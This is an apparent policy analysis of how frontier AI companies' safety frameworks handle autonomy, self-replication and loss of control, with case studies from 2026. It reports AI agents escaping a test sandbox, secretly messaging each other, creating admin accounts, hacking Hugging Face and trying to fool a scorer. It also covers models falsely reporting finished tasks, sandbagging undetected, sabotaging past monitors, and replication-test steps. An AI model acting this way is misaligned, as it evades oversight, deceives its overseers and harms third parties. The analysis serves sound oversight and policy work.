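Under the previous version of its framework, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. METR recorded this limit, which is no longer in the framework. Meta uses the same test and gives a score of at least 40 percent as an example of what it would accept from a model that has passed one of its first-stage checks. If the score measures honesty, a model could lie in up to 60 percent of cases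 and still score 40 percent.

Neither number is hard to meet, and lying under pressure is only loosely related to escaping control. xAI still weakened its commitments by removing its limit, because outsiders can catch a company that exceeds even a bad limit.

Microsoft added loss of control to its list of tracked risks in February 2026 but is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the revision to the EU code of practice and to laws in California and New York. xAI takes its definition of loss of control from the same code. Naver, the South Korean internet company, also lists loss of control, but METR doesn't count Naver among the companies with capability thresholds.

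### Replication, and the companies that leave autonomy out

A model meets Magic's replication threshold if, given access to its own weights, it can keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds "to create arbitrarily many replicas of itself". This definition is clear but oddly narrow, since it excludes a model that pays for its servers through legal freelance work. Magic said that a model reaching such a level would require strong safeguards, and it promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

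Meta lists autonomous replication and models stealing their own weights as "emerging" concerns. It says it has not set a threshold because evaluation methods are too new, a reason that is weaker now that UK AISI has published its tests. xAI, much like OpenAI, treats a model copying itself across servers as a hacking skill that it already tracks. Google DeepMind notes that its security measures also guard against a model stealing its own weights, but admits that RAND did not design its security scale for that case.

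Amazon gives no reason for omitting replication and loss of control. Its framework concerns abilities that could cause serious harm "if misused", and a model that escapes on its own doesn't fit that description. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, covers biological threats and hacking in what it calls an initial list. The Canadian company Cohere focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

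Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets no threshold for replication, automated research or loss of control. Nvidia has the clearest reason for such an omission, since it reports having no frontier models in development. It grades products partly by how much freedom an agent has. An autonomous agent under human oversight falls in the fourth of five risk categories, and one that acts without user approval falls in the fifth, which requires approval from an independent committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. Restricting what a product may do can therefore lower its category. None of the larger developers' autonomy thresholds depends so directly on an agent's permissions.

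| Company | Version and date | Autonomy-related threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Accelerating AI research; automating a research team; stealth that could undermine control | For research, a safety case and recommended security; for stealth, periodic risk assessments |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | A senior engineer's research work or faster AI progress; evading tests or monitors | Further analysis; if rated high or critical, validated safeguards |
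| Microsoft | February 2026 | Several days' work or most expert coding; automating all AI research | Safeguards that lower the rating, or a pause |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Full automation of frontier AI development | Security measures; no deployment without safeguards |
| xAI | June 2026 | Loss of control named, with no published level | Proceed only if xAI finds the risk acceptable |
| Nvidia | August 2025 | Agents that act without user approval | Detailed assessment and committee approval |
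| Magic | As compared by METR, December 2025 | Self-funded replication; replacing senior researchers or dramatically faster progress | Strong safeguards |
| Naver | As compared by METR, December 2025 | Loss of control named, with no capability threshold | Conditions for halting deployment |
| G42 | As compared by METR, December 2025 | None | None specific to autonomy |
| Cohere | As compared by METR, December 2025 | None | None specific to autonomy |

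### The same model at different companies

Suppose a new model can do several days of office and coding work without help. Given its own weights, it can rent a server with stolen card details and install a working copy of itself. It can't replace a research team, it hasn't sped up its developer's progress, and it is bad at noticing when someone is monitoring it.

Microsoft would rate this model "high" and have to hold it back until safeguards lowered the rating. Meta would run its harder tests, probably find that the model fails them, and release it without safeguards specific to loss of control. The model would not reach any of Google DeepMind's three autonomy thresholds or Amazon's single one. xAI would have no published threshold to compare it with. Magic might have to treat the model as dangerous if it could keep paying for more copies of itself. The fraud or hacking might cross a separate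 cyber threshold at some of these companies, but they could all follow their own autonomy rules fully and still reach different decisions.

A joint standard can't simply average the companies' thresholds, because they measure different things that can't be converted into one another. Microsoft counts days of work, Amazon asks whether people are still needed in AI development, and Meta looks partly at whether a model can fool its monitors. A standard limited to what the companies with research thresholds already agree on would apply only at full automation, which is very late. Microsoft's threshold would apply much sooner but would cover many useful agents that pose little danger. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised to write a common framework, but Microsoft and Cohere are the only signatories among the ten companies in the table.

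The usual defence of this variety is that different firms face different risks. This is right about Nvidia and about a company that sells a narrow tool to a few business customers. It is also reasonable for weapons advice, where the danger depends heavily on who can use the model and whether the company publishes the weights. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, which Meta thinks may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. The danger an escaped model poses to everyone else would also depend little on whether a search company or a social network built it.

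Microsoft argues more convincingly that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. Nobody yet knows which measure best predicts danger, so there is some value in companies trying several. They would learn more if each also ran its rivals' tests on its own models and published the results.

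## What companies did when models came near the thresholds

A threshold can change a company's decisions only if someone can tell when a model is near it. This is hard to tell for replication, because nobody can responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. It is also hard for automated research, where Anthropic and OpenAI both had to make close judgments in 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI paused part of its training even though no autonomy threshold required it to.

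### Testing replication in pieces

UK AISI built RepliBench by working backwards from a successful replication. It adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a machine could fail, and split the four abilities that replication needs into steps small enough to test. The result was 20 groups of tests with 65 tasks in total. In one group, the agent has to open an account with a cloud provider and get past simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to take a set of model weights off a server whose security varies from task to task. A third tests whether the agent can install a working copy of itself on another machine, and whether that copy can do the same. The institute ran all the tasks in a sealed environment and simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

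These tests are better at showing that a model can't replicate than that it can, because the chance of a mistake grows over the full sequence. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 90 percent of the time would get through all twenty in a row only about 12 percent of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again. It would also face fraud teams and system administrators looking for it.

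The conclusion that a model "cannot" replicate has weak points. Somebody might help the model, for instance by passing an identity check for it, so that it wouldn't need that ability itself. Tests also underestimate a model's ability if it doesn't give its best effort. UK AISI saw some models report that they had finished tasks they had never started. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that looked ethically dubious.

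UK AISI tested seven models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of them when the institute used the hardest versions. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts at a single task would pass. It makes some sense for replication because an escaped agent may need to succeed only once, but an agent that fails an identity check six times in a row might get caught.

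The models were good at renting machines and sending cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on the weights and to set up lasting copies. UK AISI saw no immediate threat, but scores were clearly rising. It expected the identity check to become much easier as image generators improved. It also suspected that mainly a lack of ability was stopping models from replicating, because in other experiments some had tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere to achieve a goal.

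Those results are from 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but OpenAI's latest reports do little to update the results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, rates it on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and self-improvement, but not on replication, which OpenAI still treats only as a research category.

One new test in the card is relevant to escape. OpenAI set its models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that form the first layer of containment in its own systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, broke through one, and Astra broke through ten. OpenAI says it has stronger barriers behind this layer. Even so, a company whose safety plan depends on containing its models should worry about a tenfold increase from one model to the next. The test doesn't cover anything an agent would have to do after escaping, such as paying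 for a server.

### Anthropic's call on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the entry-level researcher threshold, a judgment it said was partly subjective. It still published a sabotage risk report, which examined whether the model might secretly undermine the work people gave it. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case about such risks only for a model that had crossed the threshold.

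This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement. If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, writing the report is a much smaller burden than being wrong. The report also suggests that the threshold had some effect, since without it Anthropic would have had less reason to write about that subject. A critic could answer that the company took on the least demanding duty attached to the threshold and kept its freedom on everything else.

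Nine months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the research threshold that replaced this one. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, although meeting the threshold did not commit the company to hold back a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

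The environment had no direct connection to the internet, but several of OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. To measure what the models could do at their best, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products and reduced their tendency to refuse. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also lacked the standing instructions that its coding product gives them and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which caused most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release.

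The report gives this order of events:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
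- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it.
- **19 July:** An alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment. It announced the incident the next day.

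OpenAI therefore took eleven days to notice that the agents had got out on 8 July, and the alert that finally alarmed it was about its own network. It stopped the tests for good more than three weeks after the June alert. OpenAI (2026) first announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true but gives OpenAI too much credit, because Hugging Face had already detected the intruders, shut them out and gone public. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, which was the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

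*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unrelated to their assigned tasks.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, while the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could pass only by cheating.

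The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI for their investigation and looked mostly at a single week. There were so many long transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important that they didn't flag.

None of this would clearly have met a replication threshold. OpenAI's summary of the incident does not describe an agent copying its own weights, and the agents seem to have been pursuing only higher test scores. But they showed some of the abilities that replication requires. They kept control of an internal service for more than a week and used strangers' accounts to store material, and OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Keeping access had been among the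 hardest tasks for the models UK AISI tested a year earlier.

OpenAI had few written rules on autonomy that could have applied. The Preparedness Framework set no danger level for replication or long-range autonomy, and the company had labelled its new loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyberattacks, which called for security controls during development, but its controls were not good enough. Promises about releases did not cover the prototype because OpenAI never meant to release it.

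A more basic problem is that testing a strong model can itself hurt people. OpenAI was running the kind of test that every safety framework relies on. To find out whether a model is near a hacking threshold, someone has to reduce its refusals and let it try to hack. This is harmless with weak models, which is partly why promises to test look like the mildest kind of commitment. If a rule adds safeguards only after the result comes in, they arrive too late to protect people during the test.

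### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that gives models computers to work on during training, and later brought it back with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. By 25 July, it had stopped training and running the research prototype and the models derived from it. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

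The pause was real but partial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that some work resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

According to the same document, OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra alone on 7 August. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work analysed fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers found other uses for most of the freed chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

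Moving chips from a restricted model to weaker ones makes sense if the threshold is meant to keep a single model with strong hacking skills from escaping. But restricting one model does very little to stop AI research from speeding up beyond anyone's control if the rest of the company carries on at full speed. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to computing power that new controls free up.

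The new monitoring may be a more lasting burden than the pause. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and its main training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model had tools. The new system starts with detectors that need little computing power and inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which read the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system needs additional computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

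Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. The Astra system card reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. Without such instructions, it broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

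### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had meanwhile been testing Astra, a model that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI first suspected that Astra was "Critical" for cyberattacks. That day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company was adding monitoring and pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

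OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a well-protected browser and some standard tools, but no further ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack. They noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

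Irregular, an outside security lab, was less impressed. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results as a reason to place Astra below the Critical threshold, but it did not. This counts against critics' expectation that companies will explain away inconvenient test results.

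In response to the rating, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and restricted its use for an initial period. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, and suggested this might be the first time a frontier company had agreed to slow one of its own models over hacking.

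OpenAI still took a lenient view of its rule that development must halt until it had specified the safeguards for "Critical" models. On 7 August it listed new security controls and continued work that met them. It could reply that it did not confirm the rating until 1 September, when the controls already existed. The rule did finally make OpenAI decide what safeguards "Critical" models require, but OpenAI set that standard after the model was finished.

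OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group, and nobody outside the company had to agree. The highest rating in the framework therefore delayed the release by weeks at most.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was better behaved. It had based a test on the Hugging Face incident, using ExploitGym's hardest problems and leaving tempting targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This measures what a model tends to do, which most thresholds do not cover. But models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and six days after the release OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

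### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced its automated research intern on 6 September, three days after releasing Astra. The announcement did not trigger the "AI self-improvement" threshold, though an ordinary reader might have expected it to from the name. The Astra system card had just placed the model below the "High" level in that category.

The two statements are compatible because an intern is more junior than the mid-career engineer that "High" describes. OpenAI's intern can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it often needs help. Over the previous six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

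OpenAI's tests for the Astra rating were closer to real work than most benchmarks. In one, the model had to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78 percent, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High". In another, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI thought Astra did well but noted that this task falls far short of running the training of a frontier model.

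However, a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it had just found that Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform without being detected. Nobody has shown that Astra did so in these tests, but the claim that a model "can't yet" do something depends on the model trying, as it did for UK AISI.

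The rating also didn't last long. On 17 November, ten weeks after the intern announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "High" for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, stayed below that threshold.

This is the clearest case of OpenAI declaring that a model had crossed a threshold related to autonomy, and it did so without an accident forcing the decision. But the declaration probably placed little extra burden on the company. A "High" rating for self-improvement calls for tighter security, and OpenAI already required its strictest security for Astra models because of their hacking skills. It announced the rating with the launch, so the public never learned whether the company would have delayed the launch.

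### Did the framework work, or did the accident?

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Did a threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Paused some training for two weeks and restricted its research systems | The attack | No |
| 25 July | Stopped training and running the research prototype | The attack | No |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security | Signs that Astra was "Critical" for hacking | Yes |
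| By 18 August | Monitored all training and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | The attack and the signs about Astra | Not for models below "Critical" |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest training run | The attack and the signs about Astra | Unclear |
| 17 November | Rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement | Test results | "High" requires tighter security |

The only threshold that clearly changed OpenAI's behaviour that summer was the one for hacking. It partly covers autonomy, since one way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit serious flaws "without human intervention". The ability to earn money or rent servers just as independently would not have met it.

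People who think the framework worked can point to the chip figures. Astra's share of the computing power fell by more than half in the week after 7 August, although the two-week pause was over by then. The July attack alone is unlikely to explain that drop, because the new restrictions applied to the model with the new rating. OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described the Astra decision as the same process applied to hacking, but doubted that the process would hold up under commercial pressure.

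The timing suggests that the accident prompted OpenAI's response. OpenAI's staff saw agents take unauthorised actions in May, June and early July, but the tests continued or soon resumed. The broad pause began on the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The company then wrote stricter security rules for its research systems, which Astra then had to meet. If the agents had stayed contained, OpenAI might still have rated Astra "Critical" in August, but its standard for adequate security would have been much lower. OpenAI came close to admitting this when it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework.

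An accident doesn't guarantee a pause either. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might call for one. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents may have been much smaller than OpenAI's, but none of the three companies had a published rule for how bad an incident has to be before training stops, so each decided for itself. Just before disclosing the attack, OpenAI described a smaller case in which it had paused, also at its own discretion, a different pre-release model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

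On balance, the accident had more effect than the framework, because it set off the widest pause and raised the standard that the framework then enforced. The "Critical" threshold still mattered because it gave OpenAI a reason to keep restricting its best model after the immediate emergency had passed. Supporters of legislation would add that each of these decisions was left to the company that stood to lose money by it. Pachocki seems to agree partly. Kahn reported that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and that he wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory. Pachocki also argued that building smarter models quickly is necessary for defence, which Kahn found hard to reconcile with slowing down.

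Aviation and many other industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that approach may be good enough for break-ins. OpenAI could rebuild its systems, delete the agents' accounts and lock away the prototype's weights because the models were still running on its own machines. If a model had copied itself to computers that OpenAI couldn't find, the company could not have switched off that copy on 20 July.

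## Whether the promises limit agents already in use

Most of the controls that OpenAI added in 2026 apply to models in its own research systems. Customers run agents in their own accounts and decide how much access to give them. The White House and Seoul commitments and Anthropic's framework do almost nothing to limit these agents. OpenAI's framework limits them a little more through its rules on hacking. Most of the effective limits are product settings, and customers can turn several of them off.

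### A week without approvals

Suppose an online shop wants to move its website to newer software. It gives a coding agent the credentials for its cloud account and a budget of $5,000, and tells it to work for a week without asking for approval. The agent can start servers, change the customer database and delete backups. If it misunderstands something on Monday night, the shop may not find out until Friday.

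The shop has also given the agent money and computing power, which a replicating model would otherwise have to get. If the agent runs on a closed model such as Claude, it can start more copies of the agent software, but they all depend on servers that run Claude, so Anthropic can cut them off. If it runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, it could install a complete copy on a rented server. Only the shop or its cloud provider could then switch that copy off, if they noticed it.

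The White House commitments don't limit how much access a customer may give an agent or how long it may run, and they don't require anyone to watch it. A signatory has to test a major new model before release, with attention to tool use and self-replication, and publish a report on it. It does both before a customer buys anything.

The Seoul commitments let a company define its thresholds by how people use a model, so a company could have declared it intolerable for a model above a certain ability to hold cloud credentials unsupervised. Nvidia comes closest, because its framework requires a committee to approve products whose agents act without the user's approval, but it has no frontier models in development. The larger developers have no such rule for customers' agents. They have to assess severe risks before deployment, but an agent botching a customer's website is not one. Amazon, Google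 and Microsoft also rent out the kind of computing power these agents use, but their Seoul promises cover their own models, not what a customer's agent does on their servers.

Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The shop's agent may meet much of the misalignment threshold, since the shop relies on it heavily and has given it sensitive access. But the threshold also requires that sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects that this may one day apply to systems inside governments, so the same agent working for a defence ministry might count. Even then, Anthropic promises mainly to report on the risk. It also plans to keep running its classifiers against weapons misuse, but they would not stop the agent from deleting a database. Anthropic leaves lesser harms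 to its Usage Policy and other work.

Under OpenAI's framework, a week of unsupervised work doesn't cross any threshold either, because long-range autonomy is only a research category. But the "Critical" rating for hacking does affect the shop. OpenAI reasoned that a model with Astra's skills could cause harm by taking unauthorised actions, whether customers or the company itself were using it. At the model's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced misalignment monitoring for all external use of Astra that involves tools. If the shop's agent runs on Astra, an automated system therefore checks its work for signs that it is exceeding its instructions.

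Of the four promises, only this one leads to monitoring of the agent's conduct during the week. The framework requires safeguards that OpenAI's leadership considers sufficient but doesn't specify this monitoring, so OpenAI could replace it with something weaker and still claim to comply. OpenAI also doesn't have to tell the shop's owner that a week is too long.

### What limits the agent in practice

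Approval prompts are the most visible limit on agents already in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic could turn the prompts off for all users in a software update without changing its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A budget limits the agent only if something other than the agent enforces it. An instruction to "spend no more than $5,000" depends on the model following it, while a cap on the payment card works even if the model ignores the instruction, though it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Similarly, issuing credentials that expire after seven days would protect the shop better than telling the agent to stop on Sunday.

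Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. They help against a customer who wants to commit fraud, but they do much less about the more likely problem with agents already in use, which is an honest customer giving an agent more access than it needs.

An agent that runs for a week is harder to monitor than one that runs for a minute. OpenAI found with a long-running model that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. For instance, the shop's agent might copy the customer database for a test, open the test server to the internet so that a tool can reach it, and then move on to another job. Each step might pass if checked separately, so a monitor has to follow the entire run to detect that the customers' data is now public.

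OpenAI says the system for Astra's external use parallels its internal one, which follows whole runs. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it could follow a whole session in Claude Code but could not reliably link separate requests made through its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. If the shop had bought its agent from a start-up that used the API, Anthropic might have seen thousands of separate requests rather than one week of work. Anthropic may have improved this since then.

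Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026 according to its *Safety* page, and Anthropic has a Constitution for Claude. These documents describe what each company aims for in training. Models don't always comply, but training can still make a practical difference. In OpenAI's simulations of browsing and office work, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

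Anthropic trains Claude to ask when an instruction is unclear. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. It sometimes pauses to get approval, and other times to request access or let the user choose between approaches. The shop has told its agent not to wait for approval, so the shop would lose at least part of this protection. The agent would have to guess where it might otherwise have asked.

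The customer's own precautions may matter most. For agents that run continuously, such as OpenClaw, OpenAI combines a sandbox, automatic review, a separate identity for the agent and detailed records of its activity. The shop could copy some of this by letting the agent work on a duplicate of the website and keeping the backups in an account the agent cannot open. But a small shop probably bought the agent to avoid hiring engineers, and it doesn't have OpenAI's engineers to set up these precautions.

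| Limit | Effect during the shop's week | Promise or product choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Default permissions and approval prompts | None, because the shop turned them off | A product choice that can change overnight |
| Spending and time limits | Strong if the card, account or credentials enforce them | The customer's or cloud provider's choice; none of the four texts sets a limit |
| Usage policy | Rules out harmful purposes but not long runs | Public rules for customers, which the company can rewrite |
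| Monitoring | Covers the run if the agent uses Astra; otherwise depends on the model and product | An announced practice; OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards but not this system |
| Published behaviour rules | Make some bad actions less likely | A public statement of aims, which the company can revise |
| The customer's own settings | As strong as the shop makes them | The customer's choice, which it can also change overnight |

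### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's February study is the best public evidence on how people use these settings. The researchers analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through the API, each a single action such as running a program or sending a message. They also examined whole Claude Code sessions, including a sample of 500,000. Claude sorted and scored the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' material.

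The median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The shop's week is more than 200 times as long as 45 minutes. Week-long runs were therefore very rare or absent among interactive users at the time, although the figures leave out jobs that nobody was following interactively.

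New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic thinks people gradually come to trust the agent. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been the keenest from the beginning, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Supervising an agent is easier in software than in many other fields because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may have to redo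 most of the work.

The API figures look reassuring, but they probably overstate human involvement because Claude sometimes reported it where there was none. About 80 percent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved somehow. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

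If the shop's agent makes 10,000 tool calls in its week and the average rate of 0.8 percent holds, about 80 of them will be impossible to undo. Most might be harmless emails to customers, but deleting the wrong backup even once could do serious damage.

Anthropic also found what it calls a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when a new model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If Anthropic is right about the overhang, people's habits and the product's settings were limiting agents' autonomy more than the models' ability was. Agents could then become much more autonomous without any new model for a company to test.

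These data cover one company's customers over a few months, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Use has grown since then. Later Anthropic research covering about 235,000 people up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examines products rather than usage. It covers 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. It records 45 fields for each agent and rates autonomy on a scale that goes up to level 5. Chat-based agents scored between 1 and 3, while browser agents scored 4 or 5 and gave users little opportunity to intervene once a task had started.

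Business agents show why rating the model alone is not enough. The AI Agent Index put them at autonomy level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing them, and at levels 3 to 5 once they were in use. A person makes most of the choices during setup, and the agent then handles incoming work by itself.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers found 13 agents with what they considered frontier levels of autonomy, and that only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer, one of the researchers, criticized developers for publishing broad safety frameworks but little evidence about the actual products, calling this a "weaker form of safety washing".

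An agent without a published evaluation may still have had a thorough private one. The AI Agent Index gave companies four weeks to correct its entries, but only 23 percent responded, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Its information also stops at the end of 2025. Even so, a customer choosing among those 13 agents could find published safety results for fewer than a third of them.

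### OpenAI's safeguards from training to deployment

Rules that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 require a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

The research rules are the most definite. OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A tool called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The most capable research models also stop if Control Room fails.

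These controls have already interrupted OpenAI's work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards.

OpenAI's safeguards for released models are less exact. The company runs further safety tests, studies alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. It says it monitors most internal and external use, including all internal use with tools. In general, then, it claims to monitor most customer use, although it had separately promised to monitor all tool use for Astra.

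The reported account doesn't mention a 35-second stop for customers' agents, and the research rules would be hard to apply to them. The shop's agent needs the internet to do its job, so an alarm that goes off when it reaches the internet would be useless. Stopping the agent halfway through moving a database could also do damage. A stop also affects only the model, so the servers the agent started and the programs it scheduled would keep running in the shop's account, at the shop's expense.

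OpenAI presents all this as current practice, and the autumn pause is good evidence that the research controls are in force. OpenAI says it also monitors customers' agents, but customers can't see what the monitoring catches. OpenAI has not said that it would have to withdraw an agent from sale if the monitoring failed.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed stricter rules of conduct, but they are not in force. On 14 September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

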